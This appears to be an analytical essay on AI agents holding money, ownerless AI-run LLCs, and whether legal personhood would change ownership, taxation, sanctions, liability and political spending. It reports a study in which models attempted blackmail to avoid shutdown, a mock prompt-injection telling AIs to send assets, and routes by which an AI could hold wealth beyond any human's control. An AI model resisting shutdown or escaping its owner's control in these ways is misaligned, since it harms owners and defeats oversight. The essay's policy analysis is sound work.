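Money in a bank is a debt the bank owes its customer. The bank decides whom to accept, can refuse a suspicious payment, and will freeze the account if a court orders it to. According to PYMNTS's *Big Banks Won’t Let Outside AI Agents Move Money* (2026), four of the biggest US banks used this power against outside agents in October 2026. They turn away customers who hand their login to an agent, and they let outside agents look at accounts but not move money by themselves.

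Other firms are more open to agents. *AI Agents Are Getting Their Own Bank Accounts* (PYMNTS, 2026) reports that Ant International has a business account that agents can use within limits. Stripe lets a business decide whether an agent may only read its accounts or also act. The article's title is misleading, because an agent with permission to use a merchant's account doesn't have an account of its own.

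A crypto wallet can work without any such institution, because the blockchain doesn't check whether a human or a program holds the secret key. Rentier Digital reports that Brian Armstrong, chief executive of the crypto exchange Coinbase, drew this contrast in March 2026, pointing out that agents cannot open bank accounts.

Coinbase also lets agents trade with less freedom, through a customer's existing account. The customer can confine the agent to a separate portfolio and choose whether it gives one recommendation, makes one trade a day or runs a strategy alone (SiliconANGLE, 2026). This arrangement is closer to a bank account than to a key on a hard drive, because the customer has passed Coinbase's checks and owns the assets, and Coinbase can close the account.

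The developer could go further and move the $40,000 into a wallet whose only key the program controls, keeping no copy herself. The law would probably still regard the money as hers, but she could not spend it. If she switched the program off, no one could move the money. This is about as close as an AI can now come to holding wealth that no human can take, and it requires neither a company nor a statute.

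The money would be less useful than the same sum in a bank. With x402, a payment standard that Coinbase created, an agent can pay for individual online services, which may be enough to buy data and computing power. Renting an office or hiring staff would be much harder, as LoPucki said of an algorithm with a bitcoin ransom. The companies that issue the main dollar-linked coins can also freeze them in a particular wallet.

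AI agents are also vulnerable to theft. In February 2026, when Coinbase released a tool to "give any agent a wallet", the crypto critic Molly White replied in *Coinbase must be concerned I'm at risk of running out of material* with a mock instruction telling any AI that read it to send her all its assets. The newsroom experiment suggests that a better version might work on some agents. A bank might block or reverse a payment made this way, while a blockchain payment is normally final. If the program lost the $40,000, only the developer would have a claim against the thief, and perhaps nobody would if she had truly given the money up.

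### How far the cases go

In every case with a reliable account, a person or company gave the AI its control and could take it back. How much that power to intervene matters depends on whether anyone uses it. Vlad Stan reads a report every day and approves each payment, while a Coinbase customer can give an agent a strategy and forget about it. The Paypers reports that in the second quarter of 2026 solo founders set up 63% of the ordinary corporations formed through Stripe's incorporation service. If such a founder leaves the finances to an agent and stops reading the reports, no colleague is there to notice a problem. The agent would then have a good deal of de facto control without any change to the public record.

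No owner in these cases seriously tried to take a profitable business away from an agent that resisted, and no court had to decide who owned the money. The cases therefore support the modest claim that an AI can run a business without legal status if its owner cooperates, but they don't test Bayern's stronger claim that it could keep the business after the owner was gone.

The amounts are also too small to support strong conclusions. Apart from Truth Terminal's windfall, the published sums range from hundreds to thousands of dollars, and several of the businesses lost money. Critics of AI personhood worry about systems that earn billions. An agent's failure to keep a PlayStation is weak evidence about those systems in either direction, especially since the models in the best-documented experiments are now about a year old or older.

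Publicity also skews the evidence. ClawBank, Meow and Coinbase all sell tools for agents and benefit from dramatic announcements, while someone using an agent to hide money has reason to keep quiet. The Miami Herald article repeats an estimate of nearly 500,000 active AI wallets using x402 by early 2026, with more than $600 million in payments between them. That is about $1,200 per wallet, but it counts payments rather than balances, so the wallets may have held far less at any one time. One person can also run thousands of wallets, and the figures don't show how many of the wallets' keys a human could still use.

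Better evidence would be a company that had no owner, whose state filings and operating agreement were open to inspection, and whose bank kept its account open knowing that it had no owner. Ideally, a court would also have rejected someone's attempt to take the company's money. The evidence ClawBank has published does not show that Manfred's company meets any of these conditions.

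## What personhood would add to control of a company

In every reliably reported case so far, a person or a human-owned company could take the business back from the AI. An AI in that position would gain a great deal from becoming a legal person with no owner, though one that already ran an ownerless company would gain much less. The table compares the four arrangements on seven powers. Its entries for the ownerless company depend on courts accepting Bayern's reading of the LLC statutes.

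| Power | AI as a human's tool | AI-run company with an owner | Ownerless LLC run by an AI | AI itself as a legal person |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Own property | The human owns it | The company owns it | The LLC owns it | The AI owns it |
| Make contracts | Binding on the human | Binding on the company | Binding on the LLC | Binding on the AI |
| Sue | The human sues | The company sues, but the owner can drop the case | The LLC sues | The AI sues |
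| Keep profits | No | Only while the owner leaves them there | Yes | Yes, unless the statute provides for an owner |
| Resist replacement or shutdown | No | No | Nobody can dismiss it, but creditors or the state can end the LLC | Like the LLC if its status resembles a company's; far better if it resembles a human's |
| Survive the owner's death or insolvency | Heirs or creditors decide | The company survives, but its new owner decides | There is no owner | There is no owner, unless the statute provides for one |
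| Claim constitutional protection | Only the human can | The company can | Uncertain | Uncertain, or extensive if its status resembles a human's |

### Property, contracts and lawsuits

Under all four arrangements, an AI can order computing power, the seller gets a binding contract, and somebody can sue if the computers never come online. The main difference is whose name is on the contract. Even *AI Rights for Human Safety* proposes only private law rights that companies already have.

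An AI that runs an ownerless LLC owns nothing itself, because the property belongs to the LLC. Alexander and colleagues illustrate why this matters with a grandfather who runs an art supply business. He is separate from the business, but as a person he can have a legal right to run it. An AI can't have such a right while the law classes it as an object, even if the company's founding documents require everyone to obey it.

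Suppose an intruder gets into the developer's ownerless LLC and replaces her trading program with his own. The LLC has a claim against him, but somebody has to bring it on the LLC's behalf, and the intruder's program now gives the instructions. The old program can't sue. If it were a legal person and held the money itself, it could sue in its own name, provided a copy was still running and could pay a lawyer. The ownerless LLC therefore protects an AI poorly against rivals who seize control of its company, and personhood would protect it better.

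A legal person can also own companies. With legal personhood, the AI could become the sole member of an ordinary LLC, with an owner's rights and limited liability. But an AI in charge of an ownerless LLC could already do much the same, because that LLC can own subsidiaries.

### The right to the profits and the right to dismiss

The largest difference in the table is between a company with an owner and one without. The owner has an enforceable claim on the profits and can dismiss the AI. She needs both rights, because an AI she could not dismiss might reinvest everything and never pay her, and she would have little reason to watch what it did if she had no claim on the profits.

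An ownerless LLC removes both rights at once. Making the AI a legal person would then take nothing more from any human, because no human would still have a claim.

The division is less sharp when a company has many owners. If the developer sold a company worth $1 million to 100,000 investors, each would have $10 at stake and no reason to spend an afternoon reading its accounts. Together they could dismiss the AI, but they might never organise a vote, leaving the AI almost as free as it would be in an ownerless company. Someone could still buy a majority of the shares because the company is hoarding cash, and then replace the AI. Nobody can do this to an ownerless LLC, because it has no shares to buy.

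Cheong warns that the line between managing someone's property and having property of one's own "can dissolve quickly in practice". This is true while the owner isn't paying attention, but the legal difference matters again as soon as she needs the money, or a divorce court, a creditor or an heir gets involved with the company.

### Shutdown, death and bankruptcy

A state can dissolve an ownerless LLC or withdraw an AI's company-like status, although officials might still have to find and stop the software. The state would have to justify its actions to the AI only if the AI had a status like a human's.

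*AI Rights with an Off-Switch* suggests criteria for that status that very few systems would meet. They include reasoning, autonomy, an identity that persists over time, perhaps consciousness, and a firm tendency to act morally and keep promises. The article concludes that today's language models don't qualify. A system that engineers could not align with human values would probably remain an object, and its owner could switch it off without asking a court. The strongest protection would therefore go to the AI systems people had least reason to fear. This is reassuring only if officials can tell a trustworthy AI from one that is pretending, and tying an A-corp's size to its record has the same weakness.

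The differences between the four arrangements are clearer when the developer dies or becomes insolvent. If she dies while the program is her tool, her heirs get the money and the program, and can delete it. If she owned a company run by the program, the company carries on and its contracts stay in force, but her heirs can dismiss the program immediately. If she goes bankrupt instead, her creditors may be able to take over or sell her interest in the company, and the program can again be dismissed. Her death or bankruptcy doesn't affect an ownerless LLC, because she has no ownership interest in it to pass to heirs or creditors.

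Lawmakers could deal with the owner's death more modestly. Cheong, writing about AI companions whose human partner has died, thinks current law should perhaps go no further than continuing existing contracts and letting the AI pay limited expenses, such as electricity. The companion would keep running but would not inherit anything.

An AI can also run out of money itself. Creditors of an ownerless LLC can sell the AI program along with the company's other assets. If a statute gave the AI a company-like status instead, it would have to specify whether the AI's code and weights count as assets. If the AI had a human's legal status, its creditors could presumably take its money but not sell the AI, since the law forbids owning people. *AI Rights with an Off-Switch* also mentions, without endorsing it, a possible right to the energy an AI needs to exist, by analogy with human rights to food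 and water. A bankrupt AI with this right could ask the public to pay for its electricity, which an LLC cannot do.

### Constitutional protection

Companies in the United States have several constitutional rights that help them keep what they own. For example, the government must compensate a company for any land it takes. In *Marshall v. Barlow's* (1978), the Supreme Court also held that federal safety inspectors needed a warrant to search a business whose owner refused them entry. An AI-run company with an owner can rely on these rights today.

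It is harder to predict what a court would do if no humans were behind the company. *Free Speech and Artificial Intelligence* (2026) discusses a similar problem about speech, citing the philosopher Christian List, who doubts that an AI can have rights of its own because he thinks such rights belong to beings with intrinsic moral significance, such as humans and other animals. But rights can also be derivative, as a company's are. Some philosophers reply that nobody can be sure whether AI systems are conscious, and that people might grant them rights as a precaution.

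If a company's constitutional rights derive from its owners, an ownerless LLC has no one to derive them from, and neither does an AI with a company-like status. Either might still argue that its rights protect its customers or readers. A statute creating AI persons would not settle whether they have constitutional rights, because legislators can't decide what the Constitution protects. Only a court that accepted an AI as something like a human could give it constitutional rights of its own, and that seems unlikely to happen soon.

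### A million dollars over twenty years

In this hypothetical example, an AI starts with $1 million and earns 20% a year for twenty years. Only the taxes and withdrawals differ between cases.

Without taxes or withdrawals, the fund grows 20% a year and reaches about $38.3 million. A 21% tax on profits, the US federal rate for corporations, reduces yearly growth to 15.8% and the final sum to about $18.8 million. If an owner also withdraws three quarters of the after-tax profit, the fund grows only 3.95% a year and ends at about $2.2 million.

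| Who has the money | Tax on profits | After-tax profit withdrawn | Fund after twenty years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anyone, with no tax | None | None | $38.3 million |
| AI as a legal person, without an owner | 21% | None | $18.8 million |
| Ownerless LLC that pays tax as a corporation | 21% | None | $18.8 million |
| AI-run company with an owner who withdraws money | 21% | Three quarters | $2.2 million |

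The AI person and the ownerless LLC end up with funds of the same size. Tax roughly halves the fund, but the owner's withdrawals shrink it by a factor of almost nine. In this example, whether somebody owns the business matters far more than whether the AI is a legal person. The equal result depends on the LLC paying tax as a corporation. US tax rules classify LLCs by their number of members, so it is not obvious how they would treat an LLC with none.

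The owner may still hold the missing $16.6 million. She withdraws about $3.5 million over the twenty years. If she invests each withdrawal at the same 15.8% and pays no further tax, she ends up with $16.6 million, and the total is again $18.8 million. In that case, ownership affects how much of the wealth a human holds, but not how much the AI's work creates. If she spends the withdrawals instead, the AI's fund is the same size but she ends up with less.

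### How far the example holds

An owner may withdraw nothing, because she is inattentive or because she sensibly leaves the money to earn 20%. Her company then also reaches $18.8 million, and its accounts look the same as an AI person's for twenty years, but she can still take everything out in year twenty-one. Critics who fear the influence an AI has while it manages a fortune should therefore worry about companies with inattentive owners as well as those with no owner. The objection to ownerless companies and AI persons is stronger if the fear is that no human will ever get the money back.

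The size of the gap also depends on the rate of return. Few investors earn 20% a year for two decades, and a strategy that works with $1 million may not work with $15 million. At 8%, the taxed fund would reach about $3.4 million if nobody withdrew anything, and $1.4 million if the owner took three quarters of the after-tax profit. The larger fund would be about two and a half times the smaller one, compared with nearly nine times at 20%.

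The example also assumes that the owner's only effect is to take money out. She might also stop a reckless trade that would have emptied the account. An AI with nobody to overrule it could easily finish with less than $2.2 million, and this risk seems serious given that strangers talked some agents into giving away stock. But a nervous owner might stop the trades that would have made the fortune.

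Humans may choose to let an AI have a share. Alexander and colleagues describe how Ryan Greenblatt and Kyle Fish offered Anthropic's Claude financial incentives in 2025 as part of their safety research, and paid by donating to a charity of Claude's "choosing". Alexander and colleagues think such offers would be more dependable if Claude could hold assets in its own name.

Personhood would let an AI that runs a company for an owner have property of its own. Suppose the owner in the example promises the AI a tenth of what she withdraws, which comes to about $350,000 over twenty years. Today the AI couldn't enforce the promise, and anything she set aside for it would normally remain hers. If the AI could own property, she couldn't take the money back once she had paid it. She would still own the company and could still dismiss the AI.

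A personhood statute would not necessarily produce the $18.8 million either, because it could give the AI an owner, cap its assets or end its status after a set time. This fund would reach a $5 million cap after eleven years, and would hold about $4.3 million if the AI's status ended after ten. If the AI had an owner, the result would depend on how much the owner withdrew.

### What legal certainty is worth

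Even if Bayern is right that the law allows an ownerless LLC, a bank, landlord or lender might refuse to deal with one because it was unsure whether a court would recognise it. A recognised legal status would remove that doubt, which makes it valuable apart from the powers that come with it.

Suppose a lender would charge a sound company 6% on a one-year loan of $1 million. The lender thinks there is a one-in-ten chance that a court will refuse to recognise the ownerless LLC, in which case it would lose everything. To expect the same return, it must charge the LLC about 17.8%, because a 90% chance of getting back $1.178 million is worth $1.06 million. If the AI can earn $200,000 with the borrowed money, it keeps $140,000 after interest at 6%, but only about $22,000 at 17.8%. Many lenders wouldn't offer the loan at any interest rate.

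On these figures, the AI loses most of what it could gain by borrowing because of legal doubt, and a statute that removed the doubt might speed up its growth considerably. This effect on borrowing supports the critics' fear that personhood would help AI accumulate wealth better than the claim that an AI needs personhood to keep its profits.

But personhood is only one way to get certainty. A legislature could say in one sentence that an LLC may exist indefinitely without members, or it could write rules for AI-run companies that have owners. Any of these would satisfy the lender if the rules were clear and the borrower had enough money. Arbel and colleagues expect businesses in high-stakes deals to avoid entities that look unable to pay damages. An AI person with $40,000 would be no more attractive than an LLC with the same amount. Arbel and colleagues also expect long-lived A-corps to build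 reputations, as ordinary companies do.

A company is in one respect a safer borrower than an AI with legal personhood, because an LLC remains the same debtor whatever software runs it. Engineers often update AI models, and Alexander and colleagues point out that it is unclear when an update teaches the same system something new and when it produces a different one. If an AI person borrows $1 million in March and its developer retrains it in June, the lender may have to argue about whether the same person still owes the money.

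Long loans raise a different worry about ownerless companies. Bayern's *Autonomous Organizations* (2021) recognises that an LLC whose rules no human can easily change may, over decades or even centuries, end up in circumstances its founder did not have in mind. A bank that gave such a company a thirty-year mortgage would want to know who could renegotiate the loan if the program stopped making sense, and what a court would do if nobody could.

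A new personhood statute would also create legal uncertainty, especially if it granted only some of the rights of a legal person. Canada gave women the vote in federal elections in 1918, but they did not count as persons for appointment to the Senate until the *Persons* case of 1929. Judges seem unlikely to resolve such uncertainty in AI's favor. Alexander and colleagues cite a 2021 survey of US court decisions that found little support for expanding legal personhood.

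A statute declaring an AI a person would not by itself settle whose identity documents a bank should check, so legislators would also have to change the banking rules. Until they do, an AI-run company with a named human owner could probably open an account more easily than an AI person could.

The present uncertainty informally restrains ownerless companies, at least those that want bank loans and office leases. It does much less to restrain an AI that keeps its money in a crypto wallet or hides behind a false owner. A legislature that wants ownerless companies to stay rare should therefore be careful about clarifying its LLC law, since doing so could remove this restraint without making any AI a legal person.

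## Whether registration, taxation and sanctions would bite

Doubts about an ownerless company's legal standing restrain it only by accident. People who support personhood as a means of control want the state to restrain businesses deliberately, by identifying who is behind them, taxing their profits and penalising them for breaking the law. Governments already do this to companies, so there is some evidence of how well it works.

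### What a register of owners shows

Beneficial-ownership reporting is meant to identify the real owners behind nominees. In the United States, the Corporate Transparency Act of 2021 required companies to report their beneficial owners to FinCEN, the Treasury's financial crime unit. Leddy writes in *Domestic entities off the hook for beneficial ownership reporting under final rule* that the reports covered owners, officers and other people with control, and that supporters hoped they would expose the abuse of shell companies.

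The requirement took effect in January 2024 and covered about 32 million companies, according to *FinCEN Permanently Eliminates BOI Reporting Requirements for US Companies and US Persons* (Bisanz, Resnikoff and colleagues, 2026). After a series of court injunctions, the Treasury stopped enforcing it against US companies in March 2025, and later that month exempted every company formed in the United States. That left about 20,000 foreign companies. In August 2026 the Treasury made the exemption permanent. It also promised to delete what Americans had already reported, according to its *FinCEN Permanently Ends Beneficial Ownership Reporting Requirements* (U.S. Department of the Treasury, 2026).

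The exemption for domestic companies may not be permanent. The Treasury created it using its power to grant exemptions under the Corporate Transparency Act, which is still law, so a later administration could write a different rule. Butler Snow's *FinCEN Finalizes Changes to the Corporate Transparency Act* says this is "not necessarily" the end of the Act for domestic companies. But a new administration would have to collect most of the information again.

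For now, the developer who puts her trading program in an Ohio LLC reports nothing to FinCEN. If she formed the company in Cyprus and registered it in Ohio, the company would have to file a report, but the report would omit her because she is American. These reporting rules give a company that wants privacy little reason to leave the United States, although LoPucki worried that AI-run companies would move to places that required less disclosure.

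Even the original rule would have shown little about AI. If the developer owned the LLC, the report would have correctly named her without disclosing that a program made all the decisions. The rule fits an ownerless LLC worse, because the Act defines a beneficial owner as an individual who has substantial control of the company or owns at least 25% of it, and a program isn't an individual. An accurate report might therefore list no owner, which would at least alert officials that something was odd, whereas a report that named a human nominee would look normal. The Act excludes nominees who act for "another individual", but someone who signs for a program isn't doing that, so she might even be the right person to list.

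LoPucki argues that a company can make an AI harder to detect, because the AI can trade and build wealth under the company's name without revealing that it is an algorithm.

A personhood statute could require every AI person to identify itself as an AI, as the A-corp registry would. Honest operators would comply, but those who wanted to avoid disclosure could form an ordinary LLC instead. Legislators could close that gap by requiring all companies to disclose when an AI runs them, but then the new status would add little. Someone would also have to verify the disclosures.

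Banks still have to ask who owns a company that opens an account. Bisanz and colleagues note that FinCEN considers this an important control, although the law requires FinCEN to revise the banks' rule as well. The rule probably restrains ownerless companies more than any current US register does, but it doesn't affect a crypto wallet whose key only the program holds.

### Who owes the tax

The forum post *Legal Personhood for Models* notes that a company has a right to earn income and a duty to pay tax on it. Supporters of personhood expect it to give AI systems the same right and duty. But AI profits don't escape tax today merely because AI systems aren't taxpayers. Suppose the trading program makes $100,000 in a very good year.

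| Arrangement | Who owes US federal income tax on the $100,000 | Taxes that may follow |
|---|---|---|
| AI as a human's tool | The developer, at her personal rate | Estate tax, if she dies rich |
| AI-run LLC with one owner | The developer by default; the LLC, at 21%, if it chooses to pay as a corporation | Tax on dividends if the LLC pays as a corporation; estate tax |
| Ownerless LLC | No clear rule; perhaps the LLC, as a corporation | None on dividends or estates, because it has no owner |
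| AI itself as a legal person | Whoever the statute names | None, unless the statute adds them |

The ownerless LLC is the only existing arrangement that leaves a real gap in the tax rules. A personhood statute could fill it, but so could a short Treasury regulation taxing LLCs with no members as corporations. The Internal Revenue Service might also decide that the developer never really gave up the business and bill her for the tax.

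Personhood could reduce the tax on AI profits. A human who trades for a living can pay up to 37% on short-term gains. At that rate, a 20% return leaves growth of 12.6% a year, and $1 million becomes about $10.7 million after twenty years. In the earlier example, an AI person paying 21% ended up with about $18.8 million. The human could also pay 21% by trading through a corporation, but she would owe more tax when she took the money out, whereas an AI with no owner never has to take it out.

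Existing rules against hoarding don't suit this case. The United States charges an extra 20% on profits that a corporation keeps beyond the reasonable needs of its business, but only if it keeps them to spare its shareholders tax, so the charge wouldn't apply to a company without shareholders. Estate tax applies only when somebody dies. Britain faced a similar problem with trusts, which can outlive everyone involved, and charges many of them up to 6% of their assets every ten years. If the AI person paid 6% at the end of each decade, it would still have $16.6 million after twenty years.

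### Why the fund keeps growing

A tax on profits takes part of each year's gain and leaves the rest to compound. If a fund earns a return *r* and pays tax at rate *t*, it grows by *r*(1 − *t*) a year, so it still grows at any tax rate below 100%. At a 20% return, the fund doubles in 3.8 years with no tax, in 4.7 years with a 21% tax, and in 7.3 years with a 50% tax. The government collects about $4.7 million from the AI person's fund over the twenty years, but the tax gives officials no control over the other $18.8 million.

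A yearly tax on the fund's assets could do more. After the 21% tax on profits, the fund grows by 15.8%, so an annual levy of about 13.6% of its assets would stop it growing. A levy of 10.2% would slow its growth to that of the company whose owner withdrew three quarters of the profit. Countries that tax personal wealth typically charge closer to 1%. A levy high enough to restrain a very successful AI would also ruin an ordinary one that earned 5%, unless the rate rose with the size of the fund.

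A profits tax also misses money that the AI spends on expanding. If the AI earns $100,000 and spends all of it on computing power for its business, it may have no taxable profit, yet it can run more copies. The tax therefore falls more heavily on an AI that saves than on one that expands. A tax on computing power would apply to both, and governments could charge it to the data centre without deciding whether the customer was a person.

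### Two courts and two pieces of software

Penalties raise a harder question because someone has to receive them. Between June 2023 and November 2024, two US courts reached very different results in cases about software whose creators had tried to give up control of it.

In the earlier case, a company called bZeroX LLC ran a platform where people could bet on cryptocurrency prices with borrowed money. US law requires most such businesses to register with the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC) and check who their customers are. In August 2021 the company transferred control to a decentralised autonomous organisation (DAO), a group whose members use blockchain tokens to vote on how to run the software. The group became Ooki DAO and kept running the platform as before. The CFTC alleged that the founders had expected the transfer to put the platform beyond regulation.

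In *Commodity Futures Trading Commission v. Ooki DAO* (2023), Judge William Orrick of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California held the DAO liable, although nobody appeared in court to defend it. The Commodity Exchange Act applies to any "person", which it defines to include associations. The DAO's token holders controlled digital keys that could change the platform's code, suspend trading and move customers' deposits, and Orrick treated them as an association that ran the platform. He imposed a penalty of $643,542, or $214,514 for each of three violations, and ordered the website's removal.

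The Ooki DAO decision is a weak precedent because it was a default judgment, although the CFTC (2023) called it precedent-setting. The judge had to assume that the CFTC's well-pleaded facts were true, and only outside groups argued the other side. Kramer Levin's *Ooki DAO Default Judgment* explains that, even with the judgment, officials would have to identify the people involved before they could seize anyone's bank balance.

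The founders were easier to find. In a separate order, the CFTC held them liable as members for any debts arising from the DAO's violations. If the DAO had been an LLC, limited liability would ordinarily have protected its members from its debts, so the lack of formal status left the humans involved more exposed.

The later case concerned Tornado Cash, a "mixer" that hides where cryptocurrency came from. For example, a user puts 100 ether into a pool with other people's deposits, gets a password, and later uses it to withdraw 100 ether to a different wallet. In 2020, in a ceremony with more than 1,100 participants, the developers permanently gave up their power to change the pool programs. North Korean hackers used the mixer to launder stolen funds. In 2022 the Treasury put Tornado Cash on its sanctions list, which barred Americans from dealing with it, and six users sued.

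The plaintiffs lost in the trial court and won on appeal. Willett (2024), in *Van Loon v. Department of the Treasury*, wrote for the appeals court that the sanctions statute lets the president block foreigners' property, and that property has to be something a person can own. Nobody could own the pool programs, because nobody could alter them, remove them or keep anyone else from using them. They differed in this way from a vending machine, the trial judge's comparison, which has an owner who can unplug it. The programs were not contracts either, because there was no one on the other side of the bargain. The court did not decide whether Tornado Cash was an "entity", and left Congress to fill the gap in the statute.

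The U.S. Department of the Treasury took Tornado Cash off its sanctions list on March 21, 2025, according to its notice in *Van Loon v. Department of the Treasury* (2025). MLex's *Tornado Cash sanctions designation was unlawful, US judge rules* (2025) reports that a final judgment in April barred the government from enforcing the designation. But one founder, Roman Semenov, stayed on the list, according to Blockhead's *Treasury Department Lifts Sanctions on Tornado Cash, Reaffirms Commitment to Cybersecurity* (2025).

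### What the cases imply for an AI

The two courts applied different statutes, but their rulings differed in large part because the Ooki token holders could stop their software, while nobody could stop the Tornado Cash pools. Most AI agents, like Ooki's platform, can be stopped. The developer can update her trading program, cancel its server or delete it, so it is a vending machine in Willett's sense. A person can also plainly own the money in its wallet.

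Sanctions could fail to apply if she destroyed her copy of the key, gave up the money, and left the program running on computers that nobody could switch off. A court that followed *Van Loon* might then rule that the program was not property. It might also struggle to identify a foreigner with an interest in the money, as the sanctions statute requires. No court has yet faced such a case.

Legal personhood could close this gap. If the program were a legal person and Congress had extended the sanctions laws to it, the Treasury could put it on the list and forbid Americans to trade with it. Congress could do the same without personhood by extending those laws to software that nobody owns, and Willett came close to inviting it to do so.

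Neither change would stop the program. The Tornado Cash pools kept running while the sanctions were in force, and Willett noted that the North Korean hackers could still get their money out. The sanctions did constrain law-abiding people. One of the six plaintiffs had used the mixer to donate to Ukraine's war effort without attracting Russian hackers, and he needed to know whether he could lawfully use it again. An AI that relied on American customers or suppliers would lose a lot from being sanctioned, whatever its legal status.

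The government can also go after money directly. In civil forfeiture it sues the property itself, as in *United States v. $124,700*, much like the old lawsuits against ships. Nobody has to decide whether whatever held the money is a person. Officials must still seize the money, which is easy with a bank account but may be impossible with a cryptocurrency wallet whose only key is inside a program they can't find.

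### The same capital in a hundred pieces

Fines and damages also work only if the defendant can pay them. In the abstract on Legal Theory Blog, Claudio Zucca asks when the limited liability that AI personhood would bring is compatible with taking proper care. On his account, personhood could weaken the restraint that its supporters expect fines and damages to provide.

Suppose a firm with $10 million runs a fleet of AI agents, and one of them causes $5 million of harm. The victims can collect the full amount. If the owner had split the same agents and capital among 100 entities with $100,000 each, the entity responsible for the same harm could pay only $100,000. The victims would get 2% of what they are owed, and the other 99 entities would keep their $9.9 million.

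Splitting also gives the owner less reason to be careful. A safety measure that costs $200,000 and cuts the chance of this accident from 10% to 1% would save the single firm $450,000 on average, so the firm should buy it. After the split, the owner can lose at most $100,000 in the accident, so the same measure would save the owner only $9,000 on average.

Human owners have long divided businesses among several companies to limit their liability. In *Walkovszky v. Carlton* (1966), a pedestrian hit by a New York taxi sued a man who allegedly owned ten companies, each with two cabs and the minimum insurance. The state's highest court held that dividing a fleet this way wasn't enough to make the owner personally liable. Ten companies need ten sets of filings and accounts, but Zucca argues that AI entities would cost almost nothing to create, so an owner could divide a business among many more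 of them.

He concludes that capital requirements become ineffective if they apply to each entity separately, which matters for any statute with a capital rule, including Delaware's draft. An owner who combines a few units of activity in each entity still keeps most of the protection. If the owner merged the 100 entities into 20, each would have $500,000, and the victims would still get only 10%.

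The developer can already split a business into ordinary LLCs, so personhood would make this worse only if it made new entities cheaper or easier to form. The simplest arrangement, in which the AI is her tool and everything she owns is at stake, protects victims best on paper, but she probably doesn't own $5 million.

### When every copy fails at once

Insurance is the usual solution when defendants can't pay. It works because accidents mostly happen to different people at different times. Zucca argues that this would not hold for AI entities running on the same model.

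Suppose 1,000 entities each have a 0.4% chance of causing $1 million of harm in a given year. If the failures are independent, about four happen in a typical year. An insurer with $10 million could pay every claim in more than 99.5% of years, the standard some insurance regulators use. Now suppose all 1,000 run on one model, which has a 0.4% chance each year of a defect that makes them all fail together. The average yearly loss is still $4 million, but there are no claims in 99.6% of years. The insurer could therefore meet the 99.5% standard with no capital, even though it would face $1 billion in claims in the remaining years.

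The standard also gives nobody a reason to prevent the disaster. Safety work that cut the chance of the defect from 0.4% to 0.1% would avoid an average of $3 million of harm a year, but the insurer's required capital would stay at zero. Zucca finds that such capital rules can offer almost no reward for preventing rare, shared failures.

Only the model's developer can fix a shared defect, and Zucca says that under current rules the developer bears a small fraction of the harm. He compares this to securitisation, in which a lender bundles its loans and sells them to investors. Lenders who don't keep any of the risk have little reason to check the borrowers, so regulators make them retain at least 5%. In his comparison, the AI developer is like the lender and the victims are like the investors, except that the victims never chose the risk and had no chance to price it.

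In the example, a developer that bore 5% of the harm would gain $150,000 a year from the safety work. If the work cost $1 million a year, the developer would skip it, although it is worth $3 million to everyone else. Bearing a third of the harm would be barely enough to justify that work, and not enough to justify safety work that cost $2 million for the same benefit. Zucca concludes that the developer would have to bear nearly all of the loss that the businesses using the model cannot pay. If nobody can observe the developer's safety work, the developer should bear the full harm that its defects cause.

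He proposes three remedies. Courts would add together the liability of entities under common control. In the splitting example, this would let the victims reach the other 99 entities and collect the full $5 million. Developers would be liable for harm from defects in their models and would hold capital to pay for it. Regulators would judge capital rules by the incentives they create, as well as by whether firms stay solvent.

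The remedy for splitting works best when a human or a company controls the entities. Ownerless AI persons might have no common controller, so the law would have to group them by model, as with tax exemptions. Making developers pay is harder if a small laboratory abroad has released a model for anyone to download and has no assets a court can reach. Zucca's argument is also theoretical, and how much it matters depends on how often whole fleets of agents fail together. The argument is still a serious problem for anyone who expects personhood to restrain AI through lawsuits, because a badly designed statute would create more defendants with less money.

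### Duties without rights

*Law-Following AI* (O'Keefe et al., 2025) proposes a way to restrain AI that avoids much of this. The law would give AI agents duties without giving them rights, and developers would design agents to obey human laws and refuse unlawful instructions, even from the people the agents work for. If the developer told her trading program to spread false rumours about a coin before selling it, the program would have a legal duty to refuse, whether or not it owned the $40,000 or anything else.

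Legislators could amend existing statutes to give AI systems duties without rights. The Commodity Exchange Act's list of persons includes associations and trusts but not AI systems, and Congress could extend the Act's prohibitions to AI agents without letting them own property or sue. Leibo and colleagues would probably call this one part of the personhood bundle, since they suggest creating a target "individual" that can face sanctions. Whether an AI with duties but no rights counts as a legal person is partly a question of definition. The lack of rights would still greatly limit its economic power, because it could not accumulate anything in its own name.

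The main objection is that a court can't take assets from an AI that has none, and Arbel and colleagues rely on the threat of that loss. Law-following AI relies more on design. Officials could test agents before release and keep those that fail out of sensitive work, and a developer could retrain or withdraw an agent that broke the law. Arbel and colleagues also mention governing AI directly by granting and denying licences, which an authority could do even if the AI had no assets.

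Design is also limited, because developers can't yet make AI systems reliably behave as intended. Arbel and colleagues cite an Anthropic study in which models, under certain conditions, attempted blackmail to avoid being shut down. An agent might also obey the law during tests and break it later. But penalties would have to work on the same unreliable systems, and they are imposed only after the harm.

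Duties alone also don't compensate anyone. If the trading program cheats a customer, retraining it won't return her money. She would need a claim against the developer, the company that made the model or an insurer. Some legal scholars think only such claims against humans and companies matter. Arbel and colleagues quote Jack Balkin's view that the key question is how to divide rights and duties among human beings when machines cause injuries. The law can also combine the two approaches by giving the AI a duty not to cheat and humans a duty to pay if it does.

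Registration, taxation and sanctions would work least well on an AI that had no owner, ran on a model from a developer nobody could sue, and already held a lot of money. If an ownerless LLC held the money, the AI's victims could already sue the LLC. If the money was only in a crypto wallet, legal personhood would give them a defendant, but they would still need the wallet's private key to collect.

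## Whether personhood matters for political power

Courts and tax officials can restrain a rich AI only while their governments want them to, and an AI with enough political influence might get the rules changed. It wouldn't need legal personhood to spend money on campaigns, persuade voters, advise officials or run a service that people can't do without. Voting and holding office do depend on legal status, but in most places that means citizenship, which companies don't have even though they are legal persons.

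### Money

An AI that runs an American company can already use the company's political rights. Since *Citizens United*, companies can spend unlimited sums on campaign advertising if they don't coordinate with a candidate, according to the National Constitution Center's *Citizens United v. FEC*. Suppose Ohio proposes a tax on automated trading, and an AI spends $50,000 of its company's profits on advertisements against the tax. The company's right to speak protects the advertisements, whoever chose them. In a passage of the ruling reproduced by Open Textbooks for Hong Kong, the Court allowed governments to require disclosure of corporate political speech. But requiring the company to put its name on the advertisements would not reveal that an AI had decided to run them.

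The developer could forbid the spending because she owns the company. If an LLC had no owner, nobody could forbid it, although a court might decide that a company with no humans behind it has weaker speech rights.

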